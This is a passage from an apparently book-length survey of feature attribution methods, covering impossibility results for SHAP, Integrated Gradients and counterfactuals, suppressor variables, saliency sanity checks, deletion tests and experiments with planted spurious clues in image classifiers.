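Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within a small range around its current value and the others stay fixed. She has two candidate answers, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and chooses between them after seeing the attribution. She can use any rule to choose, including one that is partly random.

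Specificity and sensitivity measure how good her rule is. Specificity is the probability that she accepts "rises" when the output does rise, and sensitivity is the probability that she switches to "falls" when it falls. Both are worst-case figures over all models with the behaviour in question. If she ignores the attribution and answers "falls" 30% of the time, her sensitivity is 0.3 and her specificity is 0.7, for a total of 1. Any other way of guessing gives the same total. By the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can exceed it.

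A variation on the credit score shows why. The table gives the scores from two models for someone with three late payments.

| Income (thousands) | 37 | 40 | 43 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 629 | 635 | 641 | 655 |
| Model B | 641 | 635 | 629 | 655 |

Model A is the lender's original formula. Model B is also additive, but its income term decreases as income goes from 37 to 43 and then rises steeply. Our applicant earns 40 and the baseline income is 50, so both models give her income a score of 635 − 655 = −20. If she earns another 3 thousand, she gains 6 points under model A and loses 6 under model B. The attribution compares an income of 40 with one of 50, but she wants to know about incomes close to 40.

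The feature score for her income can also change when the effect of a small raise does not. If we leave model A unchanged between 37 and 43 but lower its score at 50 to 615, the feature score becomes +20. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model has both.

The proof assumes that the feature has room to vary around its current value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the small range the user is asking about. A single training example outside that range is enough. The family of possible models must also be able to combine the chosen local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do.

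This affects two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, which means finding changes that would improve a person's outcome. A positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature will raise the output. The other is detecting spurious features, such as the watermark. A score of zero doesn't imply that the model doesn't use the feature. Even in the original credit formula, an applicant with the average income gets a score of 0 for income, although each additional thousand would still add 2 points. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021), who interpreted Shapley values close to zero as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result. The Shapley values alone could not establish this conclusion, though the theorem doesn't show that it was wrong.

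### How much the worst case matters

A lender might never build model B, and could rule it out by guaranteeing that a higher income never lowers the score. That would defend the lender's model better than it defends the attribution, because the borrower would know from the guarantee that a raise can't hurt her. Under the theorem, attributions can still be useful when people know more about the model, but those people have to say what they know.

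Bilodeau and colleagues also look beyond the worst case, at models of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They show that, for suitable baselines, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have different signs for between a quarter and a half of these models.

For example, let n = 2 and let the baseline consist of −0.8 and 0.8 with equal weight. The score is then 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens in roughly 31% of draws. If the baseline is 0.8 alone, they disagree in about 2% of draws. Average error rates therefore depend heavily on the baseline, and results for one family of models may not carry over to another.

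The plain gradient does better on very local questions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can perfectly distinguish models that are sensitive to a sufficiently tiny change in a feature from models that aren't. Complete and linear methods still can't do better than guessing here, because distant baseline values affect their scores. The gradient failed in the first section's example, where a bonus had stopped growing, because the question there was about the whole change since the baseline, which complete and linear methods do capture.

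### Tests on eight datasets

The theorem doesn't rule out that feature scores are more informative for networks trained on real data than for the models in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables of data on wines, credit approvals, chess outcomes, *E. coli* proteins and the age of abalone. The other three contained images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects.

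To get the correct answers, they changed one feature at a time in each of 20 test examples, by up to 10% of the feature's full range in either direction, and recorded how the network's output responded. In the recourse test, they predicted that raising a feature would raise the output if its attribution exceeded a threshold. In the spurious-feature test, they predicted that the network was sensitive to a feature if the absolute value of its attribution exceeded a threshold. They varied the threshold to measure the trade-off between true and false positives.

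SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all of these tests. LIME, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, did much better on some of the tables. On the images, every method was close to guessing. The results appear as curves without summary figures, so the exact size of the differences is hard to tell.

The recourse test may be unnecessarily hard on SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In the original credit formula, a below-average income gets a negative score, even though raising it would improve the total. A rule that takes a negative score to mean that raising the feature lowers the output would therefore give the wrong advice. A careful user could avoid this mistake by checking whether the applicant is above or below the baseline. The same problem may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better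 with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, since the sign of the score matches the average slope along the path when no value lies below the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues chose their rule because published studies use attributions this way, so the experiment is a fair test of that practice but weaker evidence about what a more careful reader could learn from the same scores.

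The image tests also used individual pixels as features and sampled ten for each test. Few people would ask about a small change to one pixel, so these tests don't settle whether a heatmap can identify an important region.

### Asking the model directly

People with access to a model can avoid the problem by changing the feature and running the model again. One more run shows whether another 3 thousand of income would raise the applicant's score. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this approach for spurious features. They assume that the output can't change faster than some known rate L, so a large effect can't be confined to an extremely narrow range. The procedure tries n random values of the feature within a distance δ of its original value and reports that the model is sensitive if any of them noticeably changes the output.

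The procedure never raises a false alarm, and the probability that it detects a change of at least ε is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five runs give a probability of about 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of sensitive models under similar conditions. A company can easily run a small model that many times, but someone refused a loan usually can't run it.

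When direct testing is impractical, the user can fit a simpler model over the range she cares about. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients, already approximate the original model in some neighbourhood. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the approximation's error. A user asking about small changes in income therefore needs a method that samples small changes in income, though a straight line may not fit well even in that neighbourhood.

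### Explanations that rule nothing out

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns particular questions about a model. In a paper since retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation provides any information about the model beyond its prediction.

Suppose we know only that a model belongs to some family F, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. Once we see its output for one input, we can rule out every member of F that gives a different output. An explanation of that output may let us rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the remaining set is measurably less complex than the set left after seeing the output alone.

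Complexity here means the Rademacher complexity of a set of functions, a standard quantity from learning theory. To compute it, one draws n random inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and finds the function in the set that best matches those labels. The set's complexity is the average quality of the best match over many repetitions. A set that can match any random labels is so flexible that knowing the model belongs to it reveals almost nothing about the model's other predictions.

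Counting the functions that an explanation rules out is not enough to tell whether it is informative. A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero at nearly every input. A zero gradient rules out the trees that jump exactly at that input, but the remaining trees can still fit random labels as well as before, so the explanation is not informative. An explanation that only repeats the prediction rules out no functions, even though it reflects the model perfectly.

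The results depend on how much is known about the model in advance.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; linear functions with tiny, steep ripples | Linear functions; functions with limited gradients and curvature |
| SHAP, marginal version | Trees of any depth; additive models built from such trees | Trees of limited depth |
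| A rule that usually holds ("for most people like this, the answer is no") | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| A rule that always holds | – | Trees of any depth |
| Some input with a different outcome | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| The nearest input with a different outcome | – | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

The gradient fails for the class of all differentiable functions because there is no limit on how sharply such a function can bend. We can alter any function in a tiny region around the input to give it the required gradient there, without changing its values at a finite set of other points. Limiting the size of the gradient doesn't prevent this. We also have to limit how quickly the gradient changes, so that its value at one point constrains the function nearby.

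This is consistent with the result that gradients describe the model perfectly for sufficiently small changes. Günther and colleagues don't count this local accuracy in gradients' favour, because the neighbourhood where it holds has an unknown and possibly vanishing size, and new inputs almost never fall within it.

SHAP uses much more of the model's behaviour, so its failure is less obvious. For a model with d features, the SHAP scores give d equations in 2^d − 1 unknown averages. The scores depend on the model's overall average and on its values at inputs that share at least one feature value with the person in question. A sufficiently deep tree can match random labels at other inputs by using tiny regions that avoid all the inputs with a shared value, so knowing the scores doesn't reduce the tree's ability to fit random labels.

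The result for additive models is consistent with SHAP recovering their terms exactly, because for one applicant SHAP recovers only one value from each curve. If the lender's income curve can take any shape, we can infer nothing about what an income of 41 contributes from knowing that an income of 40 contributes −20.

Dependent features create another problem, because the marginal version of SHAP also uses inputs that never occur, such as a homeowner who pays no property tax. Suppose we change the earlier model only for that impossible applicant, giving 3 points instead of 1. A real homeowner's SHAP scores then change from ½ for the home and 0 for the tax to +1 and −½, although the model's output is the same for every real applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that in a continuous version of this situation, SHAP can be completely uninformative about predictions for real data.

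For trees of limited depth, the proof of the positive result for SHAP uses the fact that subtracting all the scores from the prediction gives the model's average output. That average narrows the set of possible trees, but the lender could publish it without the scores. The proof therefore doesn't show that the individual scores for income or late payments help anyone.

### Explanations that cover a region

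Some explanations remain informative for very complex models because they describe a whole region of inputs. For example, a lender might guarantee that it refuses every applicant with an income under 42 and more than two late payments. Anyone who knows this rule can predict the outcome for other applicants who fit it, however complicated the model is elsewhere. If the rule holds for only 95% of those applicants, the exceptions can fall anywhere among them when the model is flexible enough, so the rule is no longer guaranteed to be informative.

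The nearest input with a different outcome also gives information about the inputs around the original. If the closest successful applicant to a refused one is 5 units away, every applicant less than 5 units away must also have been refused. Practical programs usually stop at the first nearby input they find with a different outcome, so they can't guarantee that all closer inputs share the original's outcome.

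A developer can also make the gradient informative by certifying that it changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input. This works even among functions whose curvature has no general limit, but someone has to check the certificate. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies a related task, in which outsiders collect decisions and their explanations and test whether they are consistent. It proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries such an audit needs.

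The definition of "informative" is all-or-nothing, so it is hard to say how much these results limit explanations of actual models. Linear functions have no curvature, and their gradients reveal them completely. As the limit on curvature rises, gradients reveal less, but they still count as informative until there is no limit. Günther and colleagues note that researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature. The theorem doesn't show whether the gradient of such a classifier is quite useful or nearly useless.

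They conclude that, without evidence that the model is simple or the explanation is stable, current methods are unsuitable for auditing high-risk systems. The proofs support requiring such evidence, but they are a weaker objection when someone already has it, or uses an explanation to form a hypothesis and then tests it by running the model.

### Useful advice sometimes has to jump

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that giving applicants useful advice can conflict with giving similar applicants similar explanations, as people often expect. Their result covers every possible attribution method. It also covers counterfactual explanations, which give a changed input that would produce the desired outcome.

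"Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot Be Robust" calls an attribution recourse sensitive if moving the input in the direction it points can produce a sufficient improvement within a distance the person can manage. When several directions work, the method may choose any of them, and when none works, it may return anything. An attribution is robust if it changes continuously with the input, so a tiny change in the input can't make the explanation jump. The paper proves that, for every reasonable definition of improvement that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can meet both requirements.

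One of their examples is a website for Dutch railway card applications, which rejects a profile picture unless the person and the background differ enough in brightness. In a simplified version, x is the background's brightness minus the person's, and the program computes x². Suppose the applicant can change x by at most 2 and needs to raise x² by at least 1.

Reducing x by 2 is enough if x is 0.75 or less, and increasing it by 2 is enough if x is −0.75 or more, so either change works between −0.75 and 0.75. A useful attribution must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it changes continuously, it must equal zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though either change would work.

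Fokkema and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on profile pictures. One rejected photograph would have been accepted with a darker background. The gradient-based methods gave every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score. The applicant could not have learned what to change from any of these maps, because brightening or darkening everything leaves the contrast as it was.

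Counterfactual explanations always give useful advice, but they fail the other requirement because a small change in the input can abruptly change the advice. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income or savings of at least 50. An applicant with 41 in income and 40 in savings would correctly be told to raise her income, while one with 40 in income and 41 in savings would correctly be told to save more.

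Fokkema and colleagues argue that usefulness should come first when the purpose is recourse. A sensible solution is to list both options instead of choosing one. The two applicants would then get almost the same list, and the jump would no longer matter much. The researchers suggest such set-valued explanations but leave the details to later work.

The conflict also disappears for some models. Suppose the approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. Every refused applicant then has exactly one nearest approved input, which changes continuously with the applicant's circumstances. A linear credit score with a fixed pass mark has a convex approval region, but the rule that accepts either high income or high savings does not.

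Inputs with two equally close solutions are usually rare in the mathematical sense that they occupy no volume. They still matter, because people on either side of such a point will receive very different advice. How many people are affected depends on where real applicants lie, which the proof doesn't address.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Even if a method works perfectly on one model, retraining the model on the same data may change the method's results. Training often includes random choices, such as which rows to sample or where to start the search. When two features are strongly correlated, a model can rely mainly on either one and make nearly the same predictions.

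Suppose two columns both measure a customer's wealth and are almost identical. One model computes three times the first column plus the second, and another swaps the weights. Their predictions hardly differ, but their attributions rank the columns in opposite orders, and each ranking accurately describes its own model.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint by independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, turns this observation into a short proof. They ask for a ranking of features that is faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up.

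Suppose two models are equally acceptable, but one relies more on income and the other more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking must place one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. Whichever feature comes first, the ranking is unfaithful to the model that relies more on the other feature. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

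The proof is hard to dispute, but it assumes that both models exist. Caraker and colleagues justify this assumption for features that are perfectly interchangeable. If two columns play the same role in the data, swapping them inside a model produces another model that is just as accurate and has the opposite ranking. Real columns are rarely perfectly interchangeable. If income predicts default slightly better than the debt ratio does, nearly all retrained models might agree on the ranking.

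To find out how often rankings change, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. All the models used XGBoost, a popular program that builds a sequence of small decision trees, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They ranked features by their average absolute SHAP scores over a fixed sample, so the survey covers a model's overall behaviour rather than individual decisions. They then looked at pairs of features whose correlation was stronger than 0.5.

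In 52 of the datasets (68%), for at least one correlated pair, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the rest. With 20 models, that means at least three. The preprint's introduction describes this result as a change in the "most important feature", but the survey didn't measure that. It would also count two unimportant features swapping places near the bottom of the list.

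The proportion of datasets with at least one unstable pair also rose with the number of features, from 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features to 93% for larger ones. A dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs has many more chances to contain an unstable one, so the higher figure doesn't show that a typical pair in it is less stable. The preprint gives the survey's statistical power to detect unstable pairs as 32% in one passage and about 60% in another, so its suggestion that the true prevalence is higher than 68% is hard to assess.

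In a breast cancer dataset that many tutorials and studies use, two measurements of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 trained models, the less common ranking of the two by importance appeared 48% of the time. A researcher who trained a single model and reported that one of them mattered more would be reporting a nearly random result.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores from many independently trained models. This gives interchangeable features the same expected score and reduces the effect of random choices during training. They recommend 25 or more models and a statistical test for pairs of features whose scores are too close to rank. The test is necessary because the averages of two equally important features will still differ slightly by chance, and such features should be ranked as tied.

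Averaging works well for a scientist who wants to know which features usually help predict a disease. It is less useful to someone who was refused a loan, because the averaged scores describe what the lender's training procedure tends to produce, while the decision came from one particular model.

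## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

Proofs can show that feature scores mislead for some models, but finding out whether they mislead for a particular trained model takes experiments. Nobody has a list of correct scores for an ordinary neural network, so experimenters need something else to compare the scores with. Bilodeau and colleagues changed features one at a time and recorded the output. Other researchers design their experiments so that they know the right features in advance. Some generate artificial data, so they know which features are related to the outcome. Others plant a clue in the training pictures and check that the model has come to depend on it. Both groups then compute the attribution and see whether the right features have high scores.

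The "right" explanation could still mean either the features related to the outcome or the features the model uses. These overlap in most datasets, but researchers can create artificial data in which they differ.

### A feature that helps without being related to the answer

Suppose a disease raises the level of some substance in the blood by 10 units. Healthy women have a level of 30 and healthy men have a level of 40. Half of the women and half of the men have the disease. A reading of 40 could come from a sick woman or a healthy man, so the reading alone isn't enough for a diagnosis. A linear model that also knows the patient's sex gets every case right:

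score = reading − 10 × male − 35,

where "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women, and a positive score means disease. With the average patient as the baseline, the marginal version of SHAP gives these contributions:

| Patient | Reading | Score | Due to reading | Due to sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy woman | 30 | −5 | −10 | +5 |
| Sick woman | 40 | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Healthy man | 40 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
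| Sick man | 50 | +5 | +10 | −5 |

Because the sick woman's reading is average, SHAP attributes her diagnosis entirely to her sex, even though women are no more likely than men to have the disease.

Statisticians call a feature like sex in this example a suppressor variable. It has no association with the target, but it improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. In the simplest case x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise, and the target is the signal. The best linear model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly and weights x₂ as heavily as x₁. In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues used such examples to show that the weights of linear models in brain imaging are easy to misread. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a similar medical case and warn that a clinician who sees that sex influences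 the model could conclude that sex affects the disease.

The conditional version of SHAP doesn't solve the problem, because it still gives half of the credit to sex. The expected score is 0 if we know only that the patient is a woman, or only that her reading is 40. Knowing both raises it to 5, so each fact gets 2.5.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out what happens when the noise in the two features is only partly shared. If the noise has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the weights of the best model have the ratio

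w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂.

When the correlation is 0.8 and x₁ has three times as much noise as x₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the weight of the feature that carries the signal, so looking only at the top of the ranking doesn't help.

They derive formulas for many methods on this problem. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP give the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise is correlated, except at inputs where the terms cancel. The nearest input with a different outcome also has a different value for the suppressor. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become, also assigns importance to the suppressor.

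A few methods give the suppressor exactly zero, and all of them use the correlations in the training data. For example, Haufe and colleagues' activation pattern replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the blood test, women and men have the same average score, so the covariance for sex is 0, while for the reading it is 25.

In 2021, Wilming and colleagues tested methods for explaining model decisions on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that distinguished the two classes appeared in the upper and lower left corners. A distractor, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right. A good classifier can use the upper right corner to subtract the distractor from the upper left. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly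 accurate at the highest signal strength.

Performance was measured as the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen other pixel, so guessing gives 0.5. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifier was nearly perfect. SHAP did moderately well, as did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through a network one layer at a time. The activation pattern came close to 1. Permutation importance and LRP gave more importance to the corner that contained only the distractor than to the corner that contained only the signal.

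### Whether the score is a mistake

The blood-test model uses the patient's sex. Changing the entry from female to male lowers the score by 10 points, so the SHAP contributions correctly describe the formula. A method that gave sex a contribution of zero would mislead a hospital that wanted to know whether its model used sex.

Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on a model can be useful, for instance when looking for faults in the model. But they argue that people who hear that a feature is "important" assume it is related to the outcome. They also object to treating features as if they could vary separately, because this introduces cases that never occur, such as a woman with a reading of 50. They propose calling a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the target.

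This definition fails when features matter only in combination. If the target is the exclusive-or of two coin tosses, neither toss is associated with it, so neither counts as important, even though the two together determine it completely. Wilming and colleagues recognise that in non-linear problems the information may lie entirely in the dependencies between features, so they limit their benchmark to linear problems. They also found that the most successful methods for single images produced maps that looked much like the average map for the whole dataset and hardly resembled the image itself. Such a map may describe the disease well but explain very little about one patient's diagnosis.

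The appropriate version of SHAP depends on the question, as the homeowner example showed. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) reports an experiment on gene data, where the aim was scientific discovery. The conditional version found more of the true features with a sparse model, which used only a few of many correlated features. The marginal version did better with a model that spread its weights over correlated features. Neither version deals with suppressors, as the sick woman's 2.5 points show.

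The SHAP score therefore correctly describes the model, but it shouldn't be read as a fact about the disease. A report could prevent that mistake by stating both that the model uses sex and that sex alone doesn't predict the disease. A doctor could then work out that the model uses sex to adjust the reading for the patient's normal level.

Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how often suppressors distort explanations in practice, and they recommend simulations with realistic data from the field in question. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends research on the problem beyond linear models. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) studies whitening, a transformation that removes the correlations between features before training. The whitening paper cites benchmarks that include brain scans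 and a text dataset with controlled references to gender, so this kind of test is no longer limited to artificial patterns of 64 pixels.

### Scrambling the network

Another way to get a known answer is to destroy what a network has learned. A trained network and one with random weights compute different things, so explanations of them should differ. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea.

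In one test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the pixels. At each stage they compared the new heatmap with the original. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures so that they had nothing to do with the content. They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

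The heatmaps from the plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to find the regions that matter. Guided BackProp failed because its heatmaps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. This variant of the gradient produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. Its heatmaps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a photograph without using a trained model.

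Integrated Gradients had mixed results. In its maps of a bird photograph, the bird was still visible after many layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost at once. The outline survived because the formula gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline, whatever the network computes. With a black baseline, a white digit on a black background will therefore usually produce a digit-shaped map.

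Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a heatmap's appearance is poor evidence that it explains the model. Later work supports that conclusion but weakens the case for using the tests to choose between methods.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results depend on the pictures. When a picture contains only a digit, both a trained network and a random one have only that digit to respond to, so the correct maps for the two could look alike. To avoid this, they made tasks with more than one object. In one task, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label was always for an object in the espresso's group. Guided BackProp highlighted both photographs for a random network, but only the espresso for the trained one. This shows that the earlier failure was partly due to the task, but the evidence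 consists mostly of example pictures, so it doesn't show how reliable Guided BackProp is.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) also points out that a method that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would do extremely well on the test, because two maps of unrelated noise have almost nothing in common. The test therefore favours noisy methods, such as plain gradients.

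The other problem is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of smooth water, no later layer can, so a correct explanation gives the water a low score both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past the randomised layer. In one such network, Binder and colleagues found that the outputs before and after randomising a layer were still strongly correlated, so a faithful explanation should also have stayed similar.

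Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes a more interpretable image classifier, reports that its heatmaps change greatly when the model's weights are random, and presents this as a sign that they highlight the regions the model uses. The result rules out a heatmap that depends only on the image, but it can't show that the heatmap is correct, since random noise would also pass the test.

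### Checking a ranking by deleting features

A more direct check is to delete the features that an attribution ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. Binder and colleagues ran a test of this kind, replacing parts of the picture with blurred patches. Guided BackProp, which did worst under randomisation, clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in this test.

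Deletion tests are also hard to interpret because a picture with grey or black squares is unlike anything in the training data. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) warn in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that the network may produce arbitrary outputs for such pictures. If the output falls, the cause could be the loss of the original pixels or the squares that replaced them. Tables have the same problem. Shuffling the sex column in the blood test creates women with a reading of 50, whom the model scores at 15, three times the highest score of any real patient.

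Gevaert and colleagues limit this problem by masking at most 15% of the pixels. Remove and retrain, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a more thorough remedy. It deletes the top-ranked pixels from the training pictures and trains a new network on what remains, so that masked pictures resemble the ones the network was trained on.

Gevaert and colleagues object that this changes the question, because the new network can learn to use other parts of the picture. In the earlier example of a lender's data, the columns for owning a home and paying property tax are identical, and the original model uses only the home column. If we delete that column and retrain, the new model can use the tax column and be just as accurate, so home ownership appears not to matter. The retrained network may also learn from the deletion itself, since masking exactly the pixels that make up a cat leaves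 a hole in the shape of a cat.

The details of the deletion also affect the result. According to Gevaert and colleagues, Tomsett and colleagues found in 2020 that scores depended heavily on whether black or random noise replaced the pixels, and on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. In their own comparison across eight datasets, Gevaert and colleagues found that results on one dataset didn't necessarily carry over to another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that Integrated Gradients and a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks tend to score relatively low in removal tests. The low scores could reflect a weakness in the methods or in the tests.

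Even a perfect deletion test would give different results from the benchmark on suppressor variables. If we delete sex from the blood test by setting it to its average, the model gives the sick woman and the healthy man the same score, 0. A method that gives sex a high score would therefore do well on the deletion test and badly on the benchmark. The two tests measure different things, so a method's average rank across them would have no clear meaning.

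### Planted clues

Planting a clue in the training data gives firmer evidence about what a model uses, provided the experimenters check that the model relies on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of children's hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. A network had to sort the hand X-rays by the child's stage of development, and the experimenters added a hospital's initials to every training picture of a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions, the clue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

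The researchers measured how much a network relied on the clue without using any heatmap. They added the clue to pictures the network had put in other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the class associated with the clue. They kept networks that switched more than 85% of the time and compared them with normal networks that switched less than 10%.

When a network relies on the tag, the ideal heatmap highlights only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared actual heatmaps with this ideal using a measure of visual similarity that gives identical pictures a score of 1. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for pictures that contained the tag.

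| Pictures | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | Ignores the tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

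The methods found the tag when the network relied on it. Guided BackProp, which had failed the randomisation tests, came closest to the ideal on all three sets of pictures. But heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the gradient's map was closer to the ideal for the network that ignored the tag than for the one that relied on it. Some of this similarity may come from areas blank in both maps, since the measure compares whole pictures. Even so, an engineer who saw the tag highlighted couldn't be confident that the network used it.

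An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at pictures without one, where a heatmap can't highlight it. On such hand X-rays, the gradient maps of affected and normal networks had a similarity of only 0.37, but an engineer with a single network has no normal one for comparison and can't tell from an odd-looking map of a hand that the network relies on a hospital's initials. The experimenters had more trouble detecting reliance on the blurred background with any of the methods, even when they knew what to look for. In a study with 200 participants, people who used SmoothGrad heatmaps also failed to reject the faulty models reliably.

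*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown clues. In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, Bastings and colleagues (2021) planted clues in the training data of text classifiers and found that how well a method worked depended on the task and the type of clue.

Planted clues can also test whether the size of a score is right. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers relabeled pictures and edited each one in a way that revealed its new label. The original content also predicted the new label, with an accuracy r that the researchers could vary.

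Suppose two labels are equally common, so guessing is right half the time, and r is 80%. If the edit becomes available first, it raises accuracy by 50 points, from 50% to 100%. If the original content comes first, the edit adds only the last 20 points. The edit's average contribution is 35 of the 50 points, so its Shapley share is 70%. For other values of r, the share is 1.5 − r, or more if the network doesn't make full use of the original content. The edit should therefore get less credit as r rises, but for some kinds of edit this trend didn't appear, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

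### The horse photographs

Feature attribution has also exposed clues that nobody planted. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a classifier that seemed good at recognising horses. Heatmaps highlighted a source tag in the corner of some horse photographs. The researchers confirmed that the classifier used the tag. When they removed it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". In an earlier demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

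These cases are good evidence that heatmaps can lead people to real faults. The heatmap of the horse photograph suggested that the network relied on the tag, and moving the tag proved it. The test was necessary because a heatmap can also highlight a tag that the network ignores, as the dog photographs showed.

The tag was also easier to find because it was something a person could name and recognise, and it occupied a small area of its own. Anyone can see that a line of text isn't part of a horse, and a researcher who knows what the clue is can cut it out and paste it elsewhere. A blurred background can be named too, but the methods still struggled with it. A heatmap shows where a clue is, and a blurred background is in the same place as a sharp one. Someone who saw high scores there would probably conclude that the network was using the scenery rather than the blur.

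Many real clues are harder to isolate in an image. Badgeley and colleagues (2019) found that a network trained to detect hip fractures relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. A hospital can look up the scanner in its records, but the scanner may leave only slight differences in contrast or texture across the whole image. If high scores were spread over the entire X-ray, a radiologist would have no particular part to cut out and move.

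## Experiments on models that rely on patterns people cannot read

The hip-fracture network relied on the scanner, which people can name, but other networks rely on unnamed patterns that people don't notice even when they look straight at them. An attribution for such a network can be correct for every pixel and still not show the reader anything they can interpret.

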